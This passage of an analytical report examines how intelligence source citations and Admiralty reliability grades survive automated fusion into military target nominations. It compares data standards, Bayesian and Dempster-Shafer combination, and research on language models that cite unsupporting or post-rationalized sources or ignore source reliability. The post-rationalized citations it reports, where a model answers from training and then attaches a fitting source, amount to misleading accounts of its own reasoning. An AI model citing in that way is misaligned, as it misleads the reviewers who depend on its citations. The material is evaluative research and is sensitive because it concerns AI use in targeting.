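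A citation is useless if its source has disappeared. If a source changes, is short-lived or is not in an agency's regular storage, ODNI requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least one year. If a product's judgments are meant to hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The product, with its citations, becomes a permanent document of record.

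The one-year minimum is short for targeting. Agencies normally archive satellite images, but a classifier's output may exist only until the next version processes the same image. If staff nominated Building 14 and a commander approved the strike 14 months later, the agency could already have deleted R4's detection without breaking the rule. The endnote would then lead to an image in which the current classifier might find nothing. For nominations, it would be safer to start the retention period when the target is no longer on any list, or at the strike, and to make it long enough for an investigation.

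### Citations as data

ODNI's *Source Citations* describes a specification for encoding the elements of an endnote in XML, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. The latest public release has a 2015 version number and was revised in May 2022. ODNI wanted to make collected information easier to trace to the judgments that use it, and to let collectors see how often analysts use what they gather.

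ODNI's companion specification, *Revision Recall*, covers withdrawals. Each notice contains the affected product's title, the notice's type and date, the reason for it, and any action recipients must take. If recall notices and citations used the same identifiers, a program could match them within seconds. In 2002, such a program would have flagged the fabricator's report each time an analyst cited it.

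With these formats, citations need not be too cumbersome for automated targeting, because a fusion tool could carry an encoded citation with each item from the moment it arrives. But the tool can pass on only what somebody has entered, so R2 and R3 would still look independent if their table were converted to XML. An evidence record needs at least one more field, "derived from", which for R3 would contain R2's identifier.

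### Secrecy and partners

The most serious obstacle to showing citations with a nomination is that some readers may not be allowed to see some sources. If a full endnote would be more highly classified than the text, ODNI lets the analyst leave out elements, as long as enough remains for an authorised person to find the source. If a report has a standard intelligence community identifier, the analyst can cite that number alone, because the numbers themselves are unclassified and releasable. Agencies should keep sourcing information in downgraded copies where they can, modify it where they must, and remove it only if necessary. They always remove it before public release.

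A bare identifier protects the source and lets a cleared officer retrieve the report, but it gives other readers almost no information. A reviewer who saw only the numbers for R2 and R3 would count two sources, which is the error the full citation was supposed to prevent. A note that the two reports share an origin could often be released even if the nature of that origin could not. Sometimes, though, the note could reveal to a third country that two services had access to the same telephone. In that case, an officer with full access should check for common origins and certify on the nomination how many independent origins there are.

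Agencies also write "tearlines", shortened versions of a report at a lower classification for wider distribution. Under ICD 206, the endnotes go after the main report and before the tearline, so people who receive only the tearline do not get them. ODNI requires the facts, judgments and confidence levels in a sanitised version to be consistent with those in the original. This keeps readers from getting a different answer, but an officer without the endnotes sees the same confidence level as one who can check them.

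ICD 208 can conflict with the rule on original sources. Under ICD 208, when reports at different classification levels contain similar information of similar credibility, analysts should use the one at the lowest level so that more people can receive the result. R2, the original, is Top Secret, and R3, the copy, is Secret. An analyst preparing the nomination for allied officers would therefore have good reason to cite R3 and drop R2. If another analyst had already cited R2 in a different paper, the two papers would seem to confirm each other. The analyst preparing the nomination could avoid this by taking the wording from R3 and adding only R2's identifier to show where the information originated.

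Partner services impose restrictions that no US directive can lift. The service that handled Curveball refused direct access to him. It later agreed to let the United States use his information publicly, on condition that nobody attributed it to the service. A partner may also let US officers read R3 but forbid them to show it to a third country's reviewer. The directive lets staff remove the citation from that reviewer's copy without marking the gap. For a nomination, they should mark it, so that the reviewer knows one supporting item is missing and can ask a cleared colleague to examine it.

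Since 2015, ODNI has instructed agencies in the directive to adopt, as soon as practicable, a method of opening cited material according to each reader's digital credentials. A reviewer with the right clearance could then go in one step from the sentence about the water tower to the transcript of the call. Other readers would see that a source existed and that they needed someone else to read it.

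## Combining graded items by explicit rules

A fusion tool that receives R1 to R5 with their grades and encoded citations must still combine them into one nomination. Some tools do this with rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as "propose a building when two independent sources support the claim that it is a command post". These rules can carry each item's grade and citation through to the result, provided the tool stores how it used every item. But no rule can compute a valid Admiralty grade for the result from the items' grades.

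### How software stores a grade

The best public examples come from cybersecurity, where organisations exchange graded reports automatically and publish their formats. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about cyberattacks, stores the letter and the number as separate tags. *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) also gives each symbol a value from 0 to 100 for scoring and filtering. Both A to E and 1 to 5 become 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. F and 6 both become 50, the same as C and 3. A program that sorted by these values would give the same rank to the F6 report that Building 14 is a clinic and to R1, a C3 report from an informant whose earlier reports staff have checked.

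MISP's file also includes a letter that NATO's code lacks, G for deliberately deceptive sources, with a value of 0. The readable list in MISP's *Admiralty Scale* stops at F, and a note above it mentions an additional code and "an inconsistency in the values". A 2 is labelled "Possible" in the mine clearance database covered by IMSMA Wiki's *Information Classification*, but "probably true" in NATO's code. An evidence record should therefore store the edition of the code along with the symbols.

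STIX, a widely used format for exchanging threat intelligence, has no standard field for the reliability letter. It has a single field called "confidence", which OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines as the creator's confidence in the correctness of the data, from 0 to 100. Mandatory tables convert other scales into this field. Kelley of the Center for Internet Security proposed this arrangement to the drafters in February 2017. A credibility number of 1 becomes 90, and 2 to 5 become 70, 50, 30 and 10. The field is left empty for a 6 and also for an item that nobody has graded.

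The same field can also hold ICD 203's likelihood terms, with 70 for "likely". A program cannot determine from a 70 whether an analyst found that a report fitted what was already known or judged an event likely. *Automation and Estimative Language* (foo.be, 2017) describes the separate vocabulary that MISP uses for the ICD 203 terms to avoid this confusion.

Some products then convert the number again. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the company's threat-intelligence software imports any value from 70 to 100 as "High" and exports "High" as 85. It keeps the original value in an archive field but neither uses nor exports it. One pass through the software would have these effects:

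| Number assigned | STIX value | Value after import and export | How STIX then labels it on the Admiralty scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 1, confirmed by other sources |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | 1, confirmed by other sources |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 3, possibly true |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 3, possibly true |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5, improbable |

Every step follows the standard's tables, yet R2 would come back as a 1 although no second source had confirmed it.

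The letter is easier to lose. dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability* shows that OpenCTI, another threat-intelligence platform, exports it in a custom field, and STIX allows receiving software to ignore custom fields it doesn't understand. dogesec proposes a shared set of labels, one for each letter and one for each number, so that both halves of a grade can pass between products. The repair is simple, but one of dogesec's sample searches, for sources better than C, would still need a rule for F, while a search for "A or B" would not.

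In a third arrangement, NATO's command systems exchange information using a data model called JC3IEDM. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, lists both reporting data and candidate target lists among the model's parts, so one model can hold the grades and the nominations. But its field names and codes can easily cause errors. According to Ulicny and colleagues, the field that corresponds to NATO's credibility number is called "accuracy", and its top three codes mean confirmation by three, two or one independent sources. A program that matched the codes by position would turn R2's 2, which means that no independent source has confirmed the report, into confirmation by two. JC3IEDM also has a field called "credibility", with values such as "reported as fact" and "reported as plausible", and Ulicny and colleagues could not establish how it relates to the others. The Multilateral Interoperability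 Programme's *What is the MIP Information Model?* says that the model's successor keeps all its operational concepts, so anyone converting grades for the newer model should check for the same problems.

### What an ordered label loses as a number

The order of the credibility labels implies only that a 2 is better than a 3. MISP's values also make the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 4 to 5 and treat a 5 as worth nothing, though neither is part of the code. The average probabilities given by Samet's captains fit neither assumption. They fell in steps of 15 to 28 points from A1 down to E5, and the worst grade kept some value. The zero matters most in a program that multiplies the values, because one item with a value of 0 would make the result 0 regardless of the other items.

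In a September 2016 debate among the drafters of STIX, Keirstead (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, argued for numerical confidence values. Keirstead expected that machines would increasingly produce new data from, say, 100 older pieces, each with its own confidence value, and would have to calculate a confidence value for the result. The simplest method could be a weighted average, which the Admiralty scale does not permit.

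Dave Cridland replied, in a message that Keirstead quoted, that the two halves of the code call for different next steps. He said that a single number hides this difference and that nobody can convert it back into a grade. John Wunder of MITRE added that if one tool sent "high" and another displayed it on the Admiralty scale, users would see "confirmed by other sources" even if no other source existed.

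The published standard has the defect Wunder predicted, because any value of 80 or more corresponds to a 1. The value also need not come from an analyst. CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* describes how the US cyber defence agency uses an algorithm to score indicators of cyberattacks and converts the scores into STIX confidence values.

Keirstead was right that a program needs numbers to combine 100 items. But those numbers must measure how strongly each item supports the claim, and Admiralty grades do not measure that, as R4 showed.

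### Matching items and removing copies

Before a program can combine items, it has to establish that they concern the same object. R1 names Building 14, R4 has coordinates, R5 has a database number, and R2 mentions only a commander's house by the water tower. US military databases assign Basic Encyclopedia numbers to a very large number of significant installations. In a data dictionary for intelligence software, NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA, 2023) recommends that staff use this number as a record's key whenever they know it. The number can link R5 to the right target folder, but it cannot establish which house the caller meant in R2. An analyst or a program has to make that match, and the evidence record should list it separately from the call, because the match can be wrong even when the transcript is accurate.

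The program then has to find copies. In STIX, an organisation that passes on an object unchanged must keep its identifier, so software can recognise an exact copy. Anyone who changes the object, even by adding a grade, must give it a new identifier. A staff officer who graded a partner's report and shared the result would create a second object. The officer should link it to the original, but the standard does not require this, and without the link a fusion tool would receive what looks like two reports.

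STIX has two suitable links, and both need care. The standard does not specify which object in a "duplicate-of" link is the duplicate or what the recipient should do about it. In a "derived-from" link, the original goes in the "source" field and the copy in the "target" field, so R2 is the source and R3 the target. An English speaker reading from source to target, however, would get "R2 derived from R3". If somebody reversed the fields to match the English, a tool searching for items derived from R2 would miss R3.

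Neither link helps if nobody has noticed the relationship. R3 has its own number, date and wording, so a program would have to compare the content of the two reports. A strict comparison would miss a rewritten copy, while a loose one could merge reports from two informants who independently saw the same meeting and described it in similar words, which would discard a real confirmation. A tool should therefore stop counting a suspected copy but keep it in the record, so that a person can reverse the decision.

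### Provenance polynomials

Once the tool has matched the items and found the copies, it must record how it used them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives a precise way to do this for database queries. Every input gets a symbol. If a rule uses two inputs together, the program multiplies their symbols. If it can reach the same result in alternative ways, the program adds the expressions for those alternatives. The resulting expression is called a provenance polynomial.

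Suppose a tool proposes a building when two independent sources support the claim, and staff have already excluded R5 as stale. The lineage of the nomination is then

R1R2 + R1R4 + R2R4

Each term is a pair that would be enough by itself. If the tool also counts R3 as a separate source, it adds the pairs R1R3, R2R3 and R3R4. But R3 repeats R2, so its correct symbol is R2, and the expression becomes

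2R1R2 + R1R4 + 2R2R4 + R2²

The term R2² comes from pairing R2 with R3. It shows that the tool used one telephone call twice to satisfy a rule requiring two sources. The coefficients of 2 show that it also counted two other pairs twice.

A program can test what happens if an item fails by replacing its symbol with 0. If R1 fails, the correct expression still contains R2R4, so the nomination still meets the rule. If R4 fails as well, the expression becomes 0 and the nomination lapses. The faulty expression would still contain R2², so the tool would keep proposing Building 14 based on a single call.

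A plain list of sources would not reveal the error, because both expressions have the same list, R1, R2 and R4, once somebody has traced R3 to its origin. The source lists in target folders have the same limitation, since they show which sources staff used but not how they used them.

The notation can also include the match between the call and the building. If M stands for the map that places the water tower next to Building 14, the expression becomes R1R2M + R1R4 + R2R4M. If staff find a second tower and withdraw the match, R1R4 remains, and R2 stays available for nominations of other buildings. Similarly, if R1 and R4 are Secret and R2 is Top Secret, a reviewer with only a Secret clearance can still check R1R4, which meets the rule without the call.

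The method exposes a common origin only if someone has recorded it, since R2R3 looks like any other pair until R3 gets the symbol R2. The 2007 version covers rules that select, join and merge records, but not exceptions such as "unless a report describes the building as a clinic", for which researchers have since proposed extensions. The expressions also grow quickly. With 100 items, a two-source rule produces 4,950 pairs, which a reviewer would need software to search. A polynomial also shows only which items a result depends on, not how strong the case is.

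### The odds for Building 14

Bayes' rule can measure the strength of the case, and it is simplest when expressed in odds. Each item has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the item would be if the building were a command post than if it were not. A program multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each item in turn:

odds afterwards = starting odds × ratio for R1 × ratio for R2 × …

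Suppose one candidate building in ten is a command post, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and each item has a ratio of 3. (That is R4's ratio if the classifier reports vehicles at 90 percent of command posts and 30 percent of other buildings.)

| Items counted | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability of a command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 243 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| All except the copy, R3 | 81 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
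| R1, R2 and R4 | 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| R2 and R4, after R1 proves to be a fabrication | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A tool that counted all five items would report 96 percent, which leaves a 1 in 28 chance that the building is something else. If it left out the copy and the stale entry, that chance would be 1 in 4.

R3 does not affect the result because ratios can be multiplied only if each one measures what its item adds to those already counted. Given R2, the partner service would have passed on the call whether or not the building was a command post, so R3's ratio is 1. If the partner had added its own information, for example by recognising the commander's voice, the ratio would be higher than 1 and the calculation should include it.

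The case for dropping R5 is less clear. By the earlier estimate of how often militias move, R5 alone would raise the probability from the starting 10 percent to about 24 percent today. That multiplies the odds by about 2.8, which makes R5 nearly as strong as the other items. An analyst who trusted the estimate could keep R5 and report about 90 percent. But the estimate is an untested assumption. Also, if staff drew up the list of candidate buildings from the same database, the starting odds would already reflect R5, and including it again would be double counting. Until someone has checked both points, 75 percent is the safer figure.

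Items can also depend on each other without being copies, and no rule can detect this from the items alone. R1's informant may have seen the trucks in the yard and guessed that leaders were meeting inside, in which case R1 and R4 share a cause. If the militia staged the call and sent the informant, R1 and R2 have a common origin that neither report reveals.

An uncertain match weakens an item too. Suppose there is an even chance that the caller in R2 meant a house by a different water tower, in which case the call has no bearing on Building 14. R2's ratio then falls to about 2, halfway between 3 and 1, and the result falls from 75 to 67 percent. Contrary evidence has a ratio below 1. If the report that the building is a clinic were three times as probable without a command post there as with one, its ratio would be one third, and it would reduce the 75 percent to 50.

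Nobody knows these ratios, which is a good reason not to trust the 75 percent as a measurement. Kantor and colleagues made a similar complaint about warnings of cyberattacks, where they thought formal reasoning about uncertainty would amount to "good mathematics chasing inadequate data". The structure of the calculation still matters, because counting all five items instead of three causes large errors for any plausible ratio. If every item had a ratio of 2, counting all five would give 78 percent and counting three would give 47 percent. With a ratio of 5, the figures would be 99.7 and 93 percent, so by counting all five the tool would understate the chance of an error by a factor of more than 20.

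### Withdrawing an item

If R1's informant turns out to be a fabricator, the tool divides the odds by R1's ratio of 3, and the probability falls from 75 to 50 percent. It can do this only if it has stored the ratio for each item. A tool that kept only the 75 percent would have to recalculate from the original reports, which might no longer exist.

Withdrawing R2 is a better test of a tool, because R3 depends on it. If the agency that produced R2 discovers that the militia staged the call, a tool that had treated all five items as independent would remove R2's ratio but still count the call through R3, and would report 90 percent. A tool that had recorded R3's dependence on R2 and excluded the stale R5 would have only R1 and R4 left, and would report 50 percent.

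STIX supports only part of this process. Only an object's creator can revoke it, revocation is permanent, and the standard does not specify what recipients should do with revoked data. In one of its examples, the recipient deletes the object and keeps some details about it. If the agency revoked R2, the partner's R3 would remain valid until the partner acted. Staff who no longer believed R3 would have to exclude it in their own system. STIX does not provide a rule for this, so when an item fails, a fusion tool should also suspend everything derived from it and recalculate every nomination that used any of those items.

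Removing an item returns the odds to what they would have been without it. That is appropriate for an informant who invented stories for money. But if the militia sent him to draw an attack onto Building 14, his report is evidence of what the militia wants the attacker to believe, and its likelihood ratio could be below 1.

Staff also have to review any grade that relied on the withdrawn item, such as R2's grade of 2, which was based partly on the call's agreement with R1.

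### Discounting unreliable sources

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has an obvious appeal for graded intelligence because it has a place for reliability. A program discounts each source by committing only part of its belief to the source's claim and leaving the rest uncommitted. If the program used MISP's values as reliabilities, R1's C would commit 0.5 to the claim that Building 14 is a command post, and R2's B would commit 0.75. Dempster's rule for two independent sources that support the same claim gives

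1 − (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.875

The two numbers in brackets are the uncommitted parts. If the program adds R3 as another B source, the result rises to 0.97, so discounting does not prevent double counting. Thierry Denœux proposed a "cautious" rule in 2008 for sources that may overlap. In a simple case like this one, it keeps only the strongest item. It would correctly give 0.75 for R2 and R3, but it would also give 0.75 for R1 and R2, losing the benefit of two independent sources. To choose between the rules, staff still need to know which items have a common origin.

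The method also starts with no estimate of how common command posts are. If the program adds the 10 percent starting figure as further evidence, the 0.875 from R1 and R2 falls to 0.47. Assigning values to the letters is also difficult, especially for F. With MISP's value of 0.5, four strangers who each said that Building 14 was a command post would produce a belief of 0.94, and so could one person with four anonymous accounts. With a value of 0, the program would ignore the woman who reported the clinic. The best rule is to send any item graded F to an analyst.

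Lotfi Zadeh found a further difficulty with Dempster's rule when sources conflict. Suppose one source assigns 0.99 of its belief to a building being a command post and 0.01 to its being a depot, while another assigns 0.99 to a clinic and 0.01 to a depot. The rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left. Only the depot is left, so the combined result is that the building is certainly a depot, which both sources considered very unlikely.

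Discounting fixes the result in this example. If both sources have a reliability of 0.9, the combined belief is about 47 percent for a command post, 47 percent for a clinic and 1 percent for a depot, with 5 percent uncommitted. That is a reasonable summary of two good sources who disagree. But the rescaling still hides how much they disagree, because 81 percent of the combined belief had gone to contradictions before it was applied. A tool that uses Dempster's rule should store that figure with the nomination, because a reviewer would want to know that the sources had flatly contradicted each other.

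### Why the fused result has no Admiralty grade

A single familiar grade, such as B2, would be convenient to display beside the nomination. Ulicny and colleagues sketched some rules that could help produce one. If two independent A2 sources make the same statement, both reports could become A1. If one B source's report of a statement is rated 2 and another B source's is rated 4, the result should "perhaps" be B3. If an A2 report conflicts with an E5 report, the program should avoid treating both as true, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. They called the complete set of rules an open issue.

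Any set of combining rules has to deal with F and 6, which have no place in the order. Under one cautious rule, a pair of items is only as good as its weaker member, and the nomination is as good as its best pair. For the letters, R1 and R2 together get a C. The pairs that include R4 cannot be graded, because R4 has an F and nobody can determine whether an F is weaker than a C. For the numbers, R1 has a 3, R2 a 2 and R4 a 3, so every pair gets a 3 and so does the nomination. The rule is consistent, but it never gives two agreeing sources a better grade than one.

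Averages hide the weakest items and ignore agreement. Kantor and colleagues illustrate the problem with two reports that each express medium confidence. If both analysts began by suspecting a serious threat and then became less worried, the two reports together should lower the alarm. If both began by expecting nothing and then became concerned, the reports should raise it. An average is medium in both cases. For Building 14, averaging the STIX values of the credibility numbers gives an even stranger result:

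| Items counted | Average STIX value | Admiralty label for that value | Probability from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 62 | Probably true | 96% |
| R1, R2 and R4 | 57 | Possibly true | 75% |
| R2 and R4 | 60 | Probably true | 50% |

When staff withdraw the fabricated R1, the average rises and the label improves from "possibly true" to "probably true", although the nomination has lost one of its three independent sources. Weights could change the figures, but removing a below-average item raises any average, even if that item supported the claim.

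Using the credibility number in the calculation causes another error, because the number already reflects corroboration. Suppose an analyst raises the credibility rating of both R1 and R2 to 1 because they agree. A program that gives items rated 1 a ratio of 5 instead of 3 would multiply 5 by 5 and get 25, when the two reports justify only 9. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the probability would be 74 percent instead of 50. The program would count the agreement twice, once through the analyst's ratings and again by multiplying the ratios. A tool should take its ratios from the source's error rates and the relevance of the item, and leave the credibility number for people to read.

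The number also depends on which reports the grader could see. Ulicny and colleagues point out that intelligence officers in different areas have different sets of reports, so two of them can correctly assign different numbers to the same item. Dean (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, raised the same problem for the letter, since one user may trust a source that another distrusts. A program that averages two officers' grades for R1 combines two views of one report and should not treat them as two pieces of evidence.

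An analyst could still grade a fused nomination by treating the tool as the source. The letter would reflect how often the tool's earlier nominations had proved right, and the number would reflect how well this nomination agreed with information the tool had not used. This grade would be legitimate, but it would describe the tool's record, not the evidence for Building 14, and nobody could calculate it from C3, B2 and F3. NATO's older standard on intelligence reports, STANAG 2022, as quoted by Ulicny and colleagues, calls where possible for an evaluation of "each separate item of information" and not merely of the report as a whole. A fusion tool can comply by displaying the original grades of R1, R2 and R4 next to the result, with R3 marked as a copy and R5 as out of date.

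## Tracing sources through trained models

Anyone can read a written rule and see how each item entered the result. A trained model has no such rule, because its behaviour comes from data. How much lineage is lost depends on whether the model turns one input into one detection, scores many items together, or writes and ranks nominations in ordinary language.

One system can use models for several of these tasks. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System's baseline capabilities include computer-vision detections and generative AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The US military has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, so a nomination's record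 would need to name the model as well as the system.

### What a log of inputs leaves open

R4, the vehicle detection at Building 14, is the easy case. The classifier produced it from one image, so recording the image's identifier and the classifier's version is enough to preserve the lineage. Feature attribution methods can only estimate which pixels produced the result, but a reviewer can open the image and look for trucks.

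Suppose a neural network takes in R1 to R5 together and gives Building 14 a score of 0.75 as a command post. Software can log all five inputs, but the score comes from a very large number of trained weights, and the effect of one item can depend on the others. For example, the network may have learned to count an informant's report heavily only when vehicles are present. Nothing in the program corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 3 for R1, or to a term such as R1R4 in a provenance polynomial. The log would look the same even if the whole score came from R5, the six-year-old database entry.

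Software can record which inputs a model received, but someone has to run experiments to find out which of them affected its output. The record can also be incomplete. If developers trained the network on the facility database, its output may still reflect the entry for Building 14 after staff remove R5 from the inputs.

A language model adds another problem because it writes its own citations. It might write "A militia commander uses Building 14" and cite R2, although the caller mentioned only a house by the water tower. It might also omit the report that the building is a clinic. A simple program can catch the omission by comparing the logged inputs with the citations, but somebody has to compare the sentence with the source to catch the unsupported citation. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from a US Air Force intelligence staff, lists as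 an open research question how to verify that language models meet ICD 203's standards, including traceability to sources.

### How often citations support the text

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations, and a second model compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. A reader who only clicked on a few links would have greatly overestimated how well the citations supported the claims.

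The method may be somewhat harsh, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. That does not easily explain why the share of supported claims fell when two models were allowed to search more. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links and topics stayed about as good as before. A fusion tool that gives a language model hundreds of items may produce the same effect.

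Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent and another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The rate depends on the questions, the sources and the strictness of the judge, so a military buyer would have to measure it on target nominations.

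The closest published material to a military report comes from disaster relief. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that language models wrote from social media posts. For Cyclone Idai, one automated judge scored the best group of machine reports at 0.827 for completeness and the human reports at 0.821, a difference well within what chance could produce. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day.

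Most of the fault lay in the input, since between 85 and 90 percent of the machine reports' figures appeared in the posts, whereas few of the official figures did. The models had filled the expected headings with the material they had. In all 12 of Kumar's comparisons, the models also gave the date, issuing organisation, series and authority less often than the human authors did. A fusion tool should therefore copy such details from each item's stored data instead of having a model write them.

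There is little evidence from intelligence work itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation in which models could draft structured notes during triage and search, but none wrote an acceptable threat report on who had carried out a complex attack. The review found no study of whether AI-assisted intelligence leads to better decisions.

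### Whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation can support a statement and still misrepresent where the statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped to cause it. A model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The paper reports this in up to 57 percent of citations.

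*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

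Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the doctored passage did contain the copied words, so a model that cited it was arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. Either way, shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage. If an old report about a depot contained the phrase "militia command post", a model might cite it instead of R1 for Building 14.

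### What models do with a source's record

Even when a language model receives the grades along with the items, the grades may not affect its answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources contradicted each other. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which answer it would choose. They then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed.

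| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

If nothing else favours either answer, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 for the source with the better record, so a model that has to choose should follow that source every time. GPT-6 Sol did so. Qwen3.8-27B could almost always name the better source, but its choices did not depend on which source it named. A buyer who tested only whether the models understood the grades would have missed this difference.

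The results on common origin are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues compared two messages that relayed a single observation with two that relayed separate observations. The difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, though GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to common origin in another arrangement of the evidence. Some models can evidently discount a copy when the text identifies it as one, but R3's text does not identify it as a copy of R2.

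The researchers also tested a format much like an evidence record. With the original text, swapping the sources' records changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 1 point. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised this to 26 points, and arranging the same facts in a ledger by source made no further difference. Adding a rule on how to weigh the evidence raised it to 64 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below 1 point throughout. Staff who give a model a well-organised evidence record would therefore also have to instruct it to use the grades, and then swap some grades to check whether it does.

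Some models follow advice even when told that its source is unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after receiving advice from a source of stated reliability. Both moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was said to be right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, or never. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found wide differences between models. Gemma followed a wrong source in 1 percent of cases when the prompt described it as 20 percent reliable and in 59 percent when the prompt said 90 percent. Qwen3-32B followed the wrong source at similar rates under both descriptions. These experiments expressed reliability as counts or percentages, so they do not show how a model would treat a rating such as C3.

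Models can also be influenced by claims whose flaws they can detect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a claim about customer retention with a margin of error at least 50 times too narrow for the sample. When reviewing the claim by itself, each model identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers then put claims with impossible statistics into discussions among four sources. Across three subjects, the impossible figures increased a source's influence about 74 percent as much as valid figures did.

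A checklist naming the exact errors to look for did not solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. On their scale, 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 means that it adopted the disputed estimate. The checklist lowered this model's score from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so it reduced the influence of bad evidence more, but also considerably reduced that of good evidence. With the checklist, Qwen 32B gave more weight to both kinds.

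### Keeping the model to single items

Models that can find a flaw in one item but miss it among four should probably examine items one at a time. A tool could use trained models to detect vehicles, transcribe calls and summarise individual reports, then combine the results by written rules. Each model output would come from a single input, and the rest of the lineage could be traced through the rules.

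*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this design. It traces errors in content and citation to the step that introduced them in three open-source research systems, in which several models search, take notes and write a report. In two of the systems, a model summarised one document at a time. Errors appeared in 1 percent of its sentences in one system and 15 percent in the other, which used a weaker model. In the third system, a model summarised all the documents from a search together, and 62 percent of its sentences had errors. The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

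They found that one system's final reports sometimes cited another model's notes instead of the original documents. This would be particularly awkward in a target folder, because the nomination would cite a summary of R1 to R5 and a reviewer would have to search for the original reports.

Hirsch and colleagues then changed the system that had made the 62 percent of errors, giving its final writer extracts from the original documents instead of another model's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and the share of citations that were correct rose from 88 to 94 percent, with no loss of quality in the reports. The test used only 50 questions, so the first gain could partly be due to chance.

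The single-item design has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the combining rules and choose their values, and the rules will miss any pattern that person did not anticipate. A learned scorer might detect that a certain kind of call followed by a certain vehicle movement usually indicates a headquarters. Some tasks also require more than one item, such as matching the house in R2 with Building 14 on a map. A model could still suggest such a match, which the tool would store as a separate claim.

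### Checking each citation

If a language model does write the nomination, the tool can require a citation for every claim and have a person or another model check it, though neither is fully reliable. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 submissions. The model and the judges gave the same verdict 56 percent of the time when the humans worked from scratch, and 72 percent when the humans edited existing judgments. They differed mainly over partial support. A second person who reviewed the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

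Partial support is likely to be common in nominations, because many claims depend on several items together. Under the scoring rule in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a sentence passes only if each cited document fully supports it. The sentence "The commander's house by the water tower is Building 14" would fail if it cited the call and the map, because neither fully supports it. The writer should split it into one sentence about the call, one about the map and a third that presents the match as an inference.

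The same track tested a model as a checker on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs of sentences and documents. Its precision and recall were both about 0.81. If half the pairs were supported, it wrongly passed about 18 percent of the unsupported citations and wrongly rejected about 19 percent of the supported ones. Suppose it had the same error rates on a set of nominations in which 60 percent of citations were sound. Among those that passed, the share of sound citations would be

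(0.6 × 0.81) / (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.87.

That is a large improvement for little effort, but about one in eight citations would still be unsound, and staff would have to review many good citations that the checker rejected. The check also cannot detect post-rationalization, because a post-rationalized citation may fully support its sentence.

### Removing items and rerunning the score

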